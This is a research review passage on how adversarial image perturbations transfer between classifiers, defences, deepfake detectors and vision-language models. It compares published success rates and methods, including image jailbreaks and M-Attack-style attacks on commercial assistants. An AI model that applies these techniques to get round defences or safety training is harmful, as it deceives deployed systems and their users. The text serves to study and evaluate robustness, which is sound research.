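Targeted rates also vary greatly between studies. For the logit attack from ResNet-50 to VGG-16, with 300 iterations and a budget of 16, Zhao and colleagues report 62.7%, Springer and colleagues 40.0% and Wang and colleagues 22.8%. On Inception-v3, they report 9.4%, 43.6% and 19.4% respectively, so the order of the studies changes. The benchmark normally adds new losses to MI-FGSM alone, so its version may have lacked DI. Different pretrained weights could also matter. Wang and colleagues recommend recent ResNet weights trained with stronger data augmentation, while Zhang and colleagues found that surrogates trained with mixup or CutMix transfer worse.

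### A commercial classifier

Zhao and colleagues also submitted perturbed versions of 100 images to Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service. With four surrogates, the logit and cross-entropy attacks each removed the correct class for 51% of images, but the logit attack produced the chosen class for 18% and the cross-entropy attack for only 7%.

Later studies report higher targeted rates, all with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. In *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective* (2022), DRA's fine-tuned surrogate reached 48.6%, compared with 19.4% for the logit attack. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) reports success on 68.4% of 500 images, compared with 46.4% for the same attack without the search for flat peaks. *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable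 Black-box Targeted Attacks* (2022) trains a generator and reports rates from 23% with "parachute" as the target to 61% with "bulldog".

These rates are hard to compare with one another or with results on ImageNet models. The service returns up to ten labels, and the studies count an attack as successful if the chosen class is among them. Its labels also differ from ImageNet's, so the researchers decided which ones were equivalent, accepting "dog" for "bulldog", for example. More than a tenth of ImageNet's classes are dog breeds, so the service might have labelled some of the photographs "dog" without any perturbation.

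### Do the perturbations contain features of the chosen class?

An untargeted perturbation can succeed by weakening the evidence for the correct class, but a targeted one presumably has to add evidence for the chosen class that other networks also respond to. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this evidence consists of robust, semantic features, which people can also understand.

This conclusion comes from an experiment that compared several attacks without a perturbation budget. The perturbations started as random noise, and the resulting images showed visible traces of the chosen class. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and the logit loss, DenseNet-121 assigned the chosen label to 84.1% of the images and VGG-16 to 74.2%. Another experiment used a single perturbation for each class, computed on a plain grey image with a budget of 16 and then added to 1,000 photographs. Averaged over all the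 classes, VGG-16 returned the chosen class for 65.9% of the photographs and ResNet-50 for 22.8%. Each network classified perturbations computed on itself, so the second experiment didn't test transfer between models, but it shows that a perturbation can carry evidence for a class regardless of the picture underneath.

The evidence that people would recognise these features is weaker. It comes from looking at example images, and the clearest of these were made with no limit on the size of the perturbation. Ilyas and colleagues' relabelled photographs also show that a perturbation towards a class can contain patterns that help to classify real photographs but that people do not notice.

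Springer and colleagues perturbed 990 photographs so that each one's representation in a ResNet-50 surrogate matched that of another photograph, then measured how closely the two representations matched in other networks. With a standard surrogate, the average cosine similarity was 0.33 in VGG-16 and 0.07 in ViT. With a surrogate trained to resist perturbations of length 0.1, it rose to 0.53 and 0.20. They infer that targeted perturbations from standard networks transfer through a slight overlap in features, or through a few very vulnerable features, and that slightly robust networks share many more features with other models.

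Targeted success rates support this. On CLIP, a network that learns to match images with captions, the logit attack succeeded on 0.4% of images with a standard surrogate, 11.2% with the slightly robust one and 26.7% with one trained at length 1. But with an even more robust surrogate, trained at length 5, the similarity in VGG-16 fell back to 0.33, no better than with a standard surrogate. Besides robust features, perturbations that transfer to ordinary networks therefore probably also use some of the faint patterns that people overlook.

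## When does transfer between image classifiers break down?

Perturbations that DI computes on ResNet-50 fool DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, on 99.0% of images. They fool a vision transformer on 36.9%, and they overturn only about 1% of an adversarially trained network's correct answers. Zhao and colleagues used the same perturbation budget (16/255) and the same photographs for all three measurements, so the differences come from the targets. Besides architecture and adversarial training, obstacles to transfer include smaller budgets, purifiers and differences in training data. Published success rates often combine the effects of several obstacles.

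### A different architecture

Zhao and colleagues chose photographs that four convolutional networks all classified correctly. They did not require the same of the vision transformer (ViT), which misclassified 5.3% of the clean photographs. DI made ViT misclassify about 33% of the photographs it had originally classified correctly. The success rate against Inception-v3, 69.8%, falls between those for ViT and DenseNet-121. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Inception-v3's relatively complex parts, such as convolutions of several sizes side by side, make it hard to transfer perturbations to. They also note that using ViT as the target protects better than some defences. Averaged over their attacks, it would rank about fourth among the nine defences they tested on ImageNet models.

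A convolutional network can also resist transferred perturbations almost as well as a transformer. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, ran ten steps of PGD on ResNet-50 with the same budget of 16/255, and counted only images that every model had classified correctly. The perturbations fooled the transformers ViT-B and Swin-B on 3.0% and 6.8% of images, and ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network of a later design than ResNet, on 8.8%. ConvNeXt's resistance may depend as much on its training as on its layers.

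The barrier also depends partly on the surrogate. Perturbations made with OPS, the strongest untargeted input transformation in the 2026 benchmark, fooled ViT-B on 65.0% of images when Wang, Zheng and colleagues used ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and on 92.8% when they used ConvNeXt-B. The ConvNeXt-B perturbations fooled ResNet-50 on 97.2% of images, so the newer network was a good surrogate for the older one too.

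The 65.0% is surprising because the benchmark by Wang and colleagues reports 90.6% for the same attack, surrogate and budget, and both studies used the benchmark's code. Removing ViT's clean errors would lower the benchmark's figure by less than a point, so they explain little of the gap. The two studies may have tested different versions of ViT, in which case the name "ViT" doesn't identify the target precisely enough.

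### A smaller budget

Zhao and colleagues repeated their tests on undefended networks with a perturbation budget of 8/255, half the usual one. The table gives raw success rates, in per cent, for plain PGD, DI and CDA. CDA trains a separate network, against a ResNet-152, to perturb any photograph in a single pass.

| Attack | DenseNet-121, 16/255 | DenseNet-121, 8/255 | Inception-v3, 16/255 | Inception-v3, 8/255 | ViT, 16/255 | ViT, 8/255 |
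|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 79.6 | 53.9 | 43.6 | 28.0 | 21.2 | 12.7 |
| DI | 99.0 | 91.6 | 69.8 | 46.4 | 36.9 | 20.7 |
| CDA | 99.2 | 45.4 | 97.8 | 34.4 | 82.1 | 15.9 |

Halving the perturbation budget from 16/255 to 8/255 weakens DI only slightly on DenseNet-121, where the perturbation was stronger than it needed to be, but it cuts the share of ViT's correct answers that DI overturns from 33% to 16%. CDA weakens far more. It seems to transfer best across architectures at 16/255, but at 8/255 it does worse than DI on all three networks. Of all the attacks compared, only PGD on a slightly robust surrogate fooled ViT on more than 30% of images at 8/255, with a rate of 41.6%.

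Very little transfer remains when perturbations are limited to 4/255. Wang, Zheng and colleagues computed OPS perturbations on ResNet-50 and tested them on ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B. The average success rate fell from 71.9% at 16/255 to 14.3% at 4/255, and the other six attacks they tried averaged less than 9% at the smaller limit. OPS still fooled ResNet-50 itself on 96.4% of images, so the optimisation had not failed.

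They argue that untargeted tests at 16/255 overstate transfer, because a change that large can disrupt a picture enough to confuse many models even if they share no particular weakness. Their own results support this only in part. Plain PGD on ResNet-50 at 16/255 had an average success rate of 6.2% on the three other networks, so a perturbation of that nominal size is not enough by itself to confuse them. PGD on an adversarially trained Swin-B averaged 78.5% on four standard networks.

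That gap seems to come more from the surrogate than from distortion. Distortion could still contribute, because perturbations from a robust surrogate can be larger under the same per-pixel limit. Zhao and colleagues measured this and found that perturbations from a strongly robust ResNet-50 changed pixel values considerably more than those from a standard one.

### Adversarially trained targets

Raw success rates are most misleading when the target is an adversarially trained network. Zhao and colleagues report a 22.1% success rate for PGD against a network they call AT, which was trained to resist changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value. AT's accuracy on the clean photographs is 77.8%, so it misclassifies 22.2% of them without any attack. The table applies the correction for clean errors to AT and to AT2, which was trained to resist perturbations of length 3 and misclassifies 23.0% of the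 clean photographs. All figures are percentages.

| Attack | AT, raw | AT, overturned | AT2, raw | AT2, overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 22.1 | 0 | 61.2 | 50 |
| MI-FGSM | 22.6 | 0.5 | 64.9 | 54 |
| DI | 22.9 | 0.9 | 62.3 | 51 |
| FIA | 25.1 | 3.7 | 68.2 | 59 |
| CDA | 26.0 | 4.9 | 73.2 | 65 |
| PGD, strongly robust surrogate | 62.0 | 51 | 87.3 | 84 |

Averaging over transformations helped PGD a lot on DenseNet-121 but gains less than one point on AT. CDA does best among the attacks that did not use the strongly robust surrogate, and it makes AT misclassify one in twenty of the images it had classified correctly. The results follow almost the same pattern on a third network, which adds layers that denoise its internal features.

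AT resists all the attacks except the one in the last row, where plain PGD on the strongly robust ResNet-50 overturns half of AT's correct answers. That ResNet-50 was trained against changes of the same size as AT was. AT's resistance to the other attacks therefore depends heavily on the attacker choosing an ordinary surrogate. The attack budget was also twice the size of the changes AT was trained against.

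The results for AT2 are harder to interpret. Every attack except the one in the last row scores between 61.2% and 73.2% against it, and DI is barely better than PGD. If the direction of the perturbation mattered much, the spread would probably be wider. A budget of 16/255 allows a perturbation about eight times as long as those used to train AT2, so the damage may come mostly from the size of the change. The objection about distortion therefore seems stronger here than for standard networks. Adding random noise of the same size to the photographs would show whether size is the main cause.

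### Preprocessing and purification

Some defences alter the input image instead of changing the classifier. Zhao and colleagues tested three simple ones, which reduce the number of colour levels, replace some pixels with their neighbours, or resize and pad the image at random. PGD succeeded against them on 100.0%, 100.0% and 98.2% of images, respectively.

These numbers are suspiciously high for transfer. The same PGD attack fooled undefended DenseNet-121 on only 79.6% of images and VGG-19 on 72.7%, and there is no obvious reason preprocessing should make a different network easier to fool. The classifier behind the three defences is probably ResNet-50, the surrogate itself. If so, the results show that simple preprocessing does not remove a white-box perturbation, but they don't measure transfer between models.

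Zhao and colleagues name different networks for two other defences. They use a wide ResNet-152 behind HGD, a denoiser trained to restore the network's internal features, and a WideResNet-50 behind DiffPure, which adds random noise to the image and then removes it step by step with a diffusion model. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, PGD succeeded against HGD on 84.5% of images. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, I-FGSM, which is nearly the same attack, succeeded against a defence of the same name on 5.9%. I-FGSM also did worse than PGD on undefended networks, but the gap was much smaller, so the two studies may well have put different classifiers behind the denoiser.

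Whether purification works depends on the kind of perturbation. The table compares DiffPure with NRP, a network trained to clean up perturbed images. The figures are raw success rates, in per cent, from Zhao and colleagues. The first row gives each defence's error on clean images.

| Attack | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|
| none | 9.8 | 8.3 |
| PGD | 78.9 | 13.1 |
| DI | 81.4 | 16.1 |
| PGD, strongly robust surrogate | 21.0 | 69.4 |
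| CDA | 3.9 | 62.0 |

DiffPure and NRP have almost opposite weaknesses, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to spatial frequency. DiffPure adds random noise that resembles fine, pixel-level perturbations, and its diffusion model removes both together, but broad patterns such as those from CDA survive. NRP was trained on perturbations that disrupt a network's internal features. These perturbations tend to be broad, so NRP handles CDA well but PGD badly.

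A result in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues fits this account. A patch-wise version of I-FGSM, which spreads part of each large change over the surrounding pixels, does about as well as MI-FGSM on ViT (16.3% versus 14.5%) but much better against DiffPure (38.3% versus 13.3%).

NRP's rate under CDA is lower than its clean error, so the usual correction does not work here. NRP was trained on perturbed images and may degrade clean ones, so clean error is only an approximate floor for a purifier.

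Zhao and colleagues conclude that DiffPure gives a false sense of security, based on evidence at the large perturbation budget of 16/255. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found a weakness even at 4/255. They put eight purifiers in front of a standard ResNet-50 and first attacked the network as though it had no purifier. This attack succeeded against DiffPure on 6.0% of images, barely above its 4.8% error rate on clean images.

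They then added a different purifier to the surrogate, a fast diffusion model called DDIM that takes three denoising steps, and computed gradients through the purifier and the classifier together. Because DDIM is random, they averaged the gradient over five purification runs, which is expectation over transformation with the purifier as the transformation. The success rate against DiffPure rose to 63.6%, and the average over the eight purifiers was 79.5%. With a single run per step instead of five, the rate against DiffPure was only 49.0%.

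These perturbations transfer from one purifier to another, but the classifier is always the ResNet-50 whose gradients the attack used. An attacker who also had to guess the classifier would presumably do worse. Success also depended heavily on the surrogate's purifier. When the surrogate simply averaged neighbouring pixels, the attack succeeded against DiffPure only 7.4% of the time.

### Training on other models' perturbations

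Defenders can also prepare for transfer by training a network on perturbations computed on other models, a method called ensemble adversarial training. PubDef (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2024) applies the same principle on a larger scale. It trains on adversarial examples from a selection of 24 public models, including convolutional networks, several kinds of transformer and CLIP, on the assumption that an attacker will use a freely available model as the surrogate.

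Zhao and colleagues attacked PubDef, a defended model, with perturbations made using ResNet-50. PGD succeeded on 48.7% of images, DI on 85.5%, and one generator-based attack on 99.3%. PubDef misclassifies only 4.6% of the clean photographs, so the perturbations caused nearly all of these errors. DI succeeded more often against PubDef than against undefended Inception-v3, where its success rate was 69.8%.

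This does not refute PubDef's original evaluation, which used a budget of 4/255. Zhao and colleagues used 16/255 and warn that the two sets of numbers are not comparable. On undefended networks, a larger budget alone raised OPS's success rate from 14.3% to 71.9%, so a defence could work well at 4/255 and still fail at 16/255. The results show only that PubDef's protection does not extend to the budget that most transfer studies use. AT's protection against ordinary surrogates does extend to that budget, but its clean error is nearly five times as high.

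### What the two models have in common

In most comparisons, the surrogate and the target differ in architecture, training data and training method at once, so it is hard to tell which difference prevents transfer. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, separated these factors by training 60 networks to distinguish authentic face images from manipulated ones. They trained one network for each combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining (on ImageNet or on face recognition) and five training sets. Four of the sets each covered one type of manipulation, such as face swapping, and the fifth covered them all.

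They perturbed 2,000 manipulated images against each detector, with a budget of 8/255, trying to make other detectors classify them as authentic. They counted only images that the target detector had correctly classified as manipulated before the perturbation, so its existing errors do not inflate the results. They used AutoAttack, a standard combination of attack methods, and CW-EOT, which averaged the gradient at each step over ten copies of the image with random rotation, shifting, rescaling and noise.

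AutoAttack and CW-EOT both fooled the surrogate on more than 99% of images, but on other detectors their success rates averaged 7.2% and 19.5%, respectively. Averaging over transformations probably accounts for some of CW-EOT's higher rate, but CW-EOT also pushes each image past the surrogate's decision threshold by a set margin, which should help transfer too.

Mamede and colleagues then compared pairs of detectors that shared one characteristic with pairs that did not, keeping the other relevant characteristics the same. The table gives the average increase in success rate, in percentage points.

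| Shared by surrogate and target | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Architecture family only | 3.7 | 7.1 |

All eight differences are statistically significant. For AutoAttack, sharing an architecture matters most and sharing training data hardly matters. For CW-EOT, sharing pretraining and training data matters more than sharing an architecture. Whether the two detectors belong to the same family (convolutional or transformer) makes a fairly small difference under either attack, which is some reason not to attribute every failure on ViT to its architecture.

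Averaging may remove content specific to one network's layers and leave patterns that the networks learned from shared training data, which would agree with the theory that shared features cause transfer. However, Mamede and colleagues did not measure gradients or internal features, and they trained each kind of detector only once. The detectors also perform a narrow task, often using cues specific to one type of manipulation, so training data may influence transfer unusually strongly here.

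Developers often fine-tune a public pretrained network on private data, but keeping that data secret does not hide which network they started from. Under CW-EOT, attacks transferred better between detectors with the same kind of pretraining. Success averaged 27% when both started from ImageNet and 33% when both started from face recognition, compared with 6% and 12% when the starting points differed.

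### Weaknesses that robust classifiers share

Transfer can also break down when only one of the two models was adversarially trained, even if they share an architecture. Wang, Zheng and colleagues ran PGD at 4/255 on a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Perturbations from the standard model fooled the robust one on 0.4% of images, and those from the robust model fooled the standard one on 5.6%.

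They then tested four adversarially trained networks (ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B) against each other. PGD's transfer rate between them averaged 5.8%. Even in the white-box setting, using the target's own gradients, PGD fooled these networks on only 14.2% to 42.0% of images. Dividing each transfer rate by the target's white-box rate gives values from 10% to 32%, with a mean of about 18%. For transfer from a standard ResNet-50 to standard versions of the other three, the same calculation gives about 3%.

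To explain this, Wang, Zheng and colleagues compared where the networks are sensitive. They marked each pixel value as +1 or −1 according to the sign of its gradient, or as 0 if the gradient was negligible, and computed the cosine between the networks' maps. The cosine was close to zero between two standard networks and between a standard and a robust one, but consistently positive between two robust ones. The robust networks' sensitive areas lay mostly on the meaningful parts of the picture. Robust training seems to leave different architectures with some of the same weak spots.

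They also claim that sophisticated attacks contribute little to this transfer, since OPS averaged 5.9%, almost exactly the same as PGD. The claim holds only at the small budget, 4/255. At 16/255, OPS averaged 48.5% and PGD 37.2%. Even at 4/255, the transformations in OPS probably helped, because it matched PGD's transfer despite being much weaker on the surrogates themselves (13.4% against 32.2% on ResNet-50, for example).

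For someone relying on one robust classifier, an average rate of 5.8% at 4/255 is still a low risk. The shared weakness is more worrying for anyone who combines several robust classifiers hoping they will fail on different images.

### A commercial service

*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) was an early large-scale study of commercial machine-learning platforms, but Zhao and colleagues point out that it covered only attacks published before 2017, such as FGSM. Zhao and colleagues submitted 100 perturbed images per attack to Google Cloud Vision. PGD changed the service's top label on 55% of images, DI on 65%, and the best generator-based attack on 94%.

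Plain PGD has a higher success rate against Google's system, an unknown commercial model, than against Inception-v3 (43.6%), but success is measured more leniently for Google's system. Because that system uses different labels, Zhao and colleagues counted any change in the top label as a success. This would include a switch between two reasonable descriptions of the same photograph, which a slight disturbance might cause. The error on clean images is zero by definition, so it can't be used to detect this problem as it normally would.

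The activation attack did better than PGD on Google's service (67% against 55%), although it had done much worse on DenseNet-121. With 100 images, each rate has a standard error of about five percentage points, so this reversal and DI's ten-point lead over PGD could both be partly due to chance. Transferred perturbations clearly can work against the service, but the test is too small and too lenient to rank most of the attacks.

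### What a failed transfer shows

A target can resist transferred perturbations without being robust. AutoAttack perturbations made on one deepfake detector fooled another on only 7.2% of images on average, but the attack fooled a detector on 99.8% when it used that detector's own gradients. The low transfer rate therefore reflects a mismatch between the two models. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 does show some robustness, because PGD with full access to its gradients succeeded on only 32.2% of images at 4/255, compared with 100% for the standard version. A model's owner who can run a white-box test should not rely on transfer results to judge robustness.

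Even when an attacker can only use transferred perturbations, the average success rate over surrogates can understate the target's vulnerability. Mamede and colleagues also counted an image as vulnerable if a perturbation from any permitted surrogate fooled the target. They excluded surrogates with the target's architecture and those whose training data included all of the target's manipulated images. Under this rule, the success rate was 29.7% for AutoAttack, 62.6% for CW-EOT and 64.5% for the two together.

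Some of that increase comes from making many attempts. A detector trained on one type of manipulation has 30 permitted surrogates. If each fooled it on 3% of images, independently of the others, at least one would succeed on 60% of images. Mamede and colleagues call the figures upper bounds, since an attacker would need feedback from the target to know which attempt had worked. The rule also allows surrogates that share the target's pretraining, the characteristic that helps CW-EOT most. Still, a target that resists most surrogates on most images may have few images on which it resists them all.

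Other kinds of attack may succeed where transfer fails. Acharya, Barnett and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems*, tested networks that decide whether a bubble on a ballot is blank or filled. They trained a substitute on the outputs of one target, a transformer called CaiT, much as Papernot and colleagues had done with MetaMind's classifier. They then used the substitute to compute perturbations with a budget of 16/255. CaiT kept a robustness score of 1.000, which presumably means it classified every perturbed ballot correctly. Its score fell to 0.500 at the same budget under an attack that queried CaiT repeatedly and kept the changes that worked. Acharya and colleagues also report that models that withstand black-box attacks from a single model still misclassify examples made on other models.

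Cox and Bunzel recommend that owners use a mix of at least three similar and dissimilar surrogates. The results for AT and DiffPure suggest a more specific rule, that at least one surrogate should have the same kind of defence as the target.

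## Do perturbations transfer between vision-language models?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and a text prompt and answers in text. A typical VLM has three parts. A vision encoder f turns the image x into a set of vectors, a projector M converts these vectors into the form in which the language model receives words, and the language model L writes the answer:

answer = L( M( f(x) ), prompt )

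The image encoder in a vision-language model is often a version of CLIP, a network that matches images with captions. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Grounding-Driven Attack* that a perturbation computed on a surrogate encoder can fail because it doesn't affect the target's encoder, or because it affects the encoder without changing the language model's answer.

The evidence on transfer between VLMs looks contradictory. Images optimised to draw harmful answers from one open VLM hardly ever worked on another. But perturbations that only change how a model describes a picture have worked on many commercial VLMs.

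### Images optimised to elicit harmful answers

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give harmful answers its developer wanted it to refuse. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested whether images that jailbreak one VLM also jailbreak others. They used more than 40 open VLMs and had another model, Claude 3 Opus, score how harmful and how helpful the answers were. Their percentages are this judge's scores, so they can't be compared with the success rates in classifier studies.

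Schaeffer and colleagues attacked 30 of the VLMs one at a time. Every optimised image worked on the model it was computed for but had little or no effect on any other. Sharing a vision encoder or a language model made no difference, and neither did safety training of the language model.

Attacking several models at once did not improve transfer either. For each of three ensembles of eight VLMs, a single image jailbroke all eight members but no model outside the ensemble. Optimising against eight models took about as many steps as optimising against one, so the image may contain something specific to each model instead of something they share.

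Transfer appeared only between nearly identical models. Four VLMs started from the same encoder, language model and initial projector weights, but three were trained on more data than the fourth. An image optimised on the fourth raised the judge's score on the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model. Transfer also weakened with further training. An image optimised on a VLM after one pass through its training data scored about 87.5% on that version, but only about 40% on the same VLM after three passes. The score without an attack was about 30%, so roughly a sixth of the effect remained.

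In another pair, the models started out identical, but one had an extra training stage in which its projector was trained alone before the projector and language model were trained together. Image jailbreaks did not transfer between these two models. Jailbreaks optimized on eight very similar surrogates scored close to the maximum on most held-out models, but the model with the extra training stage still resisted the attack. Schaeffer and colleagues report that serious efforts to find transferable image jailbreaks mostly failed, but they do not claim that such jailbreaks are impossible.

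### Changing how a model describes an image

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, perturbed one photograph so that a VLM would describe it as if it were another, here called the reference image. This resembles a targeted attack on a classifier, except that the target is a whole image instead of a class.

Their method, M-Attack, uses no language model as a surrogate. It works on three CLIP encoders and maximises

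E[ (1/m) · Σⱼ cos( fⱼ(T(x′)), fⱼ(T′(r)) ) ]

where x′ is the perturbed image, r is the reference image, m is the number of encoders, and T and T′ are random crops enlarged to full size. The attack draws new crops at every step, so like DI it averages over transformations across its steps.

Li and colleagues had the target VLM describe the perturbed image and the reference image, then had a language model rate the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. They counted a score above 0.3 as a success. On 100 images with a perturbation budget of 16, M-Attack's success rate was 95% against both GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, 94% against o1, 78% against Gemini 2.0 Flash, 29% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 37% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

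The table shows how much these rates depend on the budget and the similarity threshold. The last three columns are percentages.

| Images | Budget | Threshold | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.3 | 26 | 11 | 1 |
| 100 | 8 | 0.3 | 82 | 46 | 5 |
| 100 | 16 | 0.3 | 95 | 78 | 29 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 0.3 | 86.8 | 76.3 | 19.4 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 0.5 | 61.4 | 44.4 | 5.5 |
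| 1,000 | 16 | 0.7 | 39.9 | 28.4 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 0.9 | 5.6 | 2.2 | 0.5 |

A threshold of 0.3 is lenient. Under the judge's instructions, descriptions that share a general theme but are not very similar score from 0.3 to 0.5, and only descriptions with the same main subject score higher. At a threshold of 0.5, M-Attack's success rate against GPT-4o on 1,000 images is 61.4%, well short of the "over 90%" in the paper's subtitle. The threshold can also change which attack looks better. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an earlier method called AnyAttack had a higher success rate than M-Attack at 0.3 (21.1% versus 19.4%) but a lower one at 0.5 (4.6% versus 5.5%).

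Li and colleagues also labelled each reference image by hand with several keywords, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", and checked how many appeared in the target model's description. With 100 images and a budget of 16, GPT-4o's descriptions contained at least a quarter of the keywords for 82% of the images, at least half for 54%, and all of them for 13%. The perturbation usually conveys the subject of the reference image but seldom the whole scene.

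### Results on newer models

Two studies from 2026 ran M-Attack on newer models with 1,000 image pairs, a budget of 16/255 and a threshold of 0.5. Yuan and colleagues measured success rates of 23.4% on GPT-5.4, 26.8% on Gemini 3 Flash and 42.1% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Compared with the 2025 results at the same threshold, the attack succeeds much less often on the GPT and Gemini models but almost eight times as often on Claude. A ranking of developers by how well their models resist the attack may therefore not hold for more than one or two generations of models.

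Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, got almost the same rates for M-Attack as Yuan and colleagues, 21.9% on GPT-5.4 and 42.5% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. (MLLM, short for multimodal large language model, is another name for a VLM.) They used five surrogate encoders instead of three, so the two extra encoders evidently made little difference to this attack. The agreement also suggests that the measurements are fairly repeatable, although both studies used GPT-4o as the judge and would share any bias it has.

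Stronger attacks transfer considerably better. The table shows the success rates, in per cent, that Jia and colleagues report for M-Attack, its successor M-Attack-V2, and their own attack, IAU-FOA. IAU-FOA matches local parts of the two images as well as their overall representations. They tested the last three models in August 2026 and did not run the original M-Attack on them.

| Target model | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | IAU-FOA |
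|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.5 | 45.4 | 69.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.9 | 52.5 | 77.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.5 | 72.3 | 82.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not tested | 32.3 | 61.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | not tested | 55.3 | 81.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | not tested | 66.9 | 75.6 |

In most cases, IAU-FOA changes how the newest of these models describe the picture, without access to their gradients. Its success rate is somewhat lower on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 than on their predecessors, but slightly higher on Gemini 3.7 Flash than on Gemini 3.5 Flash.

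*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), which presents M-Attack-V2, reports success rates of 60–61% on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, its two hardest targets. At a budget of 4, every transfer attack it evaluated was weak on both models.

Differences in how the studies measure success may explain why GPT-6 models appear almost twice as easy to fool as GPT-5.6 Sol, which would be surprising if true. The M-Attack-V2 paper follows the protocol of Li and colleagues, whose usual threshold was 0.3, and its main results use only 100 image pairs. Attacks seem to succeed more often on such small sets. Jia and colleagues tested three attacks on six commercial models, and each attack's average success rate was about 10 percentage points higher on 100 pairs than on 1,000. For M-Attack-V2, the rates were 63.8% and 53.7%. The original version of M-Attack-V2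 may also be stronger because it selects its own surrogate encoders.

Letting a model reason before answering barely changes how often an attack succeeds. Yuan and colleagues compared three models with and without their reasoning mode, and M-Attack's success rate went from 23.4% to 23.0% on GPT-5.4, from 49.2% to 45.6% on Claude Opus 4.6, and stayed at 26.8% on Gemini 3 Flash. They think the perturbation corrupts the visual information before the reasoning begins. Li and colleagues similarly suggest that a model's reasoning and ordinary versions share their vision components and that the reasoning happens only in text.

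A judge's score can have a floor, like a classifier's error rate on clean images. Yuan and colleagues ran four older attacks on 12 models. On 11 of them, the attacks had success rates of at most 2%, but on Gemma-3-27B they were scored as successful on 9% to 16% of images. This probably reflects how Gemma writes descriptions or how the judge scores them. Correcting for a floor of 12.5%, the average of the four rates on Gemma, reduces M-Attack's success rate on that model from 18.9% to about 7%.

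### What cropping and other transformations contribute

In the ablations by Li and colleagues, the attack mostly failed without random crops, even though the surrogates' representations of the perturbed and reference images were then the most similar. This is another case of overfitting to the surrogates. It was essential to crop the perturbed image, but cropping the reference image made little difference.

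Crop size also affects transfer. With crops covering 50% to 100% of the image, the attack succeeded on 95% of images for GPT-4o and 26% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With crops of 10% to 40%, the rates fell to 57% and 0%. Small crops vary more, but a tenth of a photograph may no longer show anything recognisable. The same trade-off between variety and distortion limits transformations in attacks on classifiers.

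Cropping may help partly because encoders rely on different parts of a picture. Zhang and colleagues identified the 20% of image patches that mattered most to each of several models. They measured the overlap between two models as the number of patches selected for both, divided by the number selected for either. The overlap was 0.095 between SigLIP (another image-and-text encoder) and a smaller CLIP model, 0.156 between SigLIP and a larger CLIP model, and 0.112 between the larger CLIP model and LLaVA, an open VLM. Two random selections would overlap by about 0.11, so the agreement is close to chance. A perturbation concentrated where one encoder is most sensitive could easily miss the regions another encoder uses. Random crops make the attack spread evidence for the reference image across many overlapping regions.

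*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* reports that even heavily overlapping crops can produce nearly perpendicular gradients, which makes the optimisation unstable. M-Attack-V2 searches for gradients that are consistent across crops. In the earlier toy calculation, the gradients of two copies had a cosine of 0.2. If the real cosine is close to zero, a larger part of each gradient varies between copies, and averaging more crops at each step should help more.

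Cropping alone is not sufficient. When Yuan and colleagues replaced the three surrogate encoders with one, M-Attack's success rate fell to 1% or 2% on each of the three commercial models tested. Li and colleagues, who used older models and a more lenient threshold, report a smaller loss of about 40% from removing the ensemble. They also found that cropping and the ensemble together produced a larger gain than the sum of their separate gains.

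How much a surrogate helps depends on the target model. Leaving out the CLIP model with the smallest patches lowered M-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o from 95% to 66%, while leaving out the one with the largest patches lowered it only to 91%. Leaving out the large-patch model mattered far more on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where it cut the rate from 26% to 3%.

Jia and colleagues compared input transformations on 100 image pairs and six commercial VLMs. Their attack averaged 67.5% with no added transformation, 81.8% with Admix, and 85.5% with their own transformation, which varies brightness and colour balance. Admix and their transformation both used five copies, so the 3.7-point difference between them comes from the kind of transformation, not from extra gradients. Some of the improvement over 67.5% may come from averaging more copies.

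This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that random colour changes worked much worse than crops, rotations or shifts. But they tested colour changes as a replacement for cropping, whereas Jia and colleagues added theirs to an attack that also prepares the images spatially. Colour changes might therefore help when combined with cropping but work poorly in place of it.

In Yuan and colleagues' ablation, removing the gradient filter lowered the attack's success rate on GPT-5.4 from 44.5% to 39.0% and on Claude Opus 4.6 from 76.8% to 72.7%, but raised it on Gemini 3 Flash from 50.8% to 53.1%. The filter's gains on the first two models are much smaller than those Jia and colleagues got from transformations, although the two attacks are too different for a close comparison.

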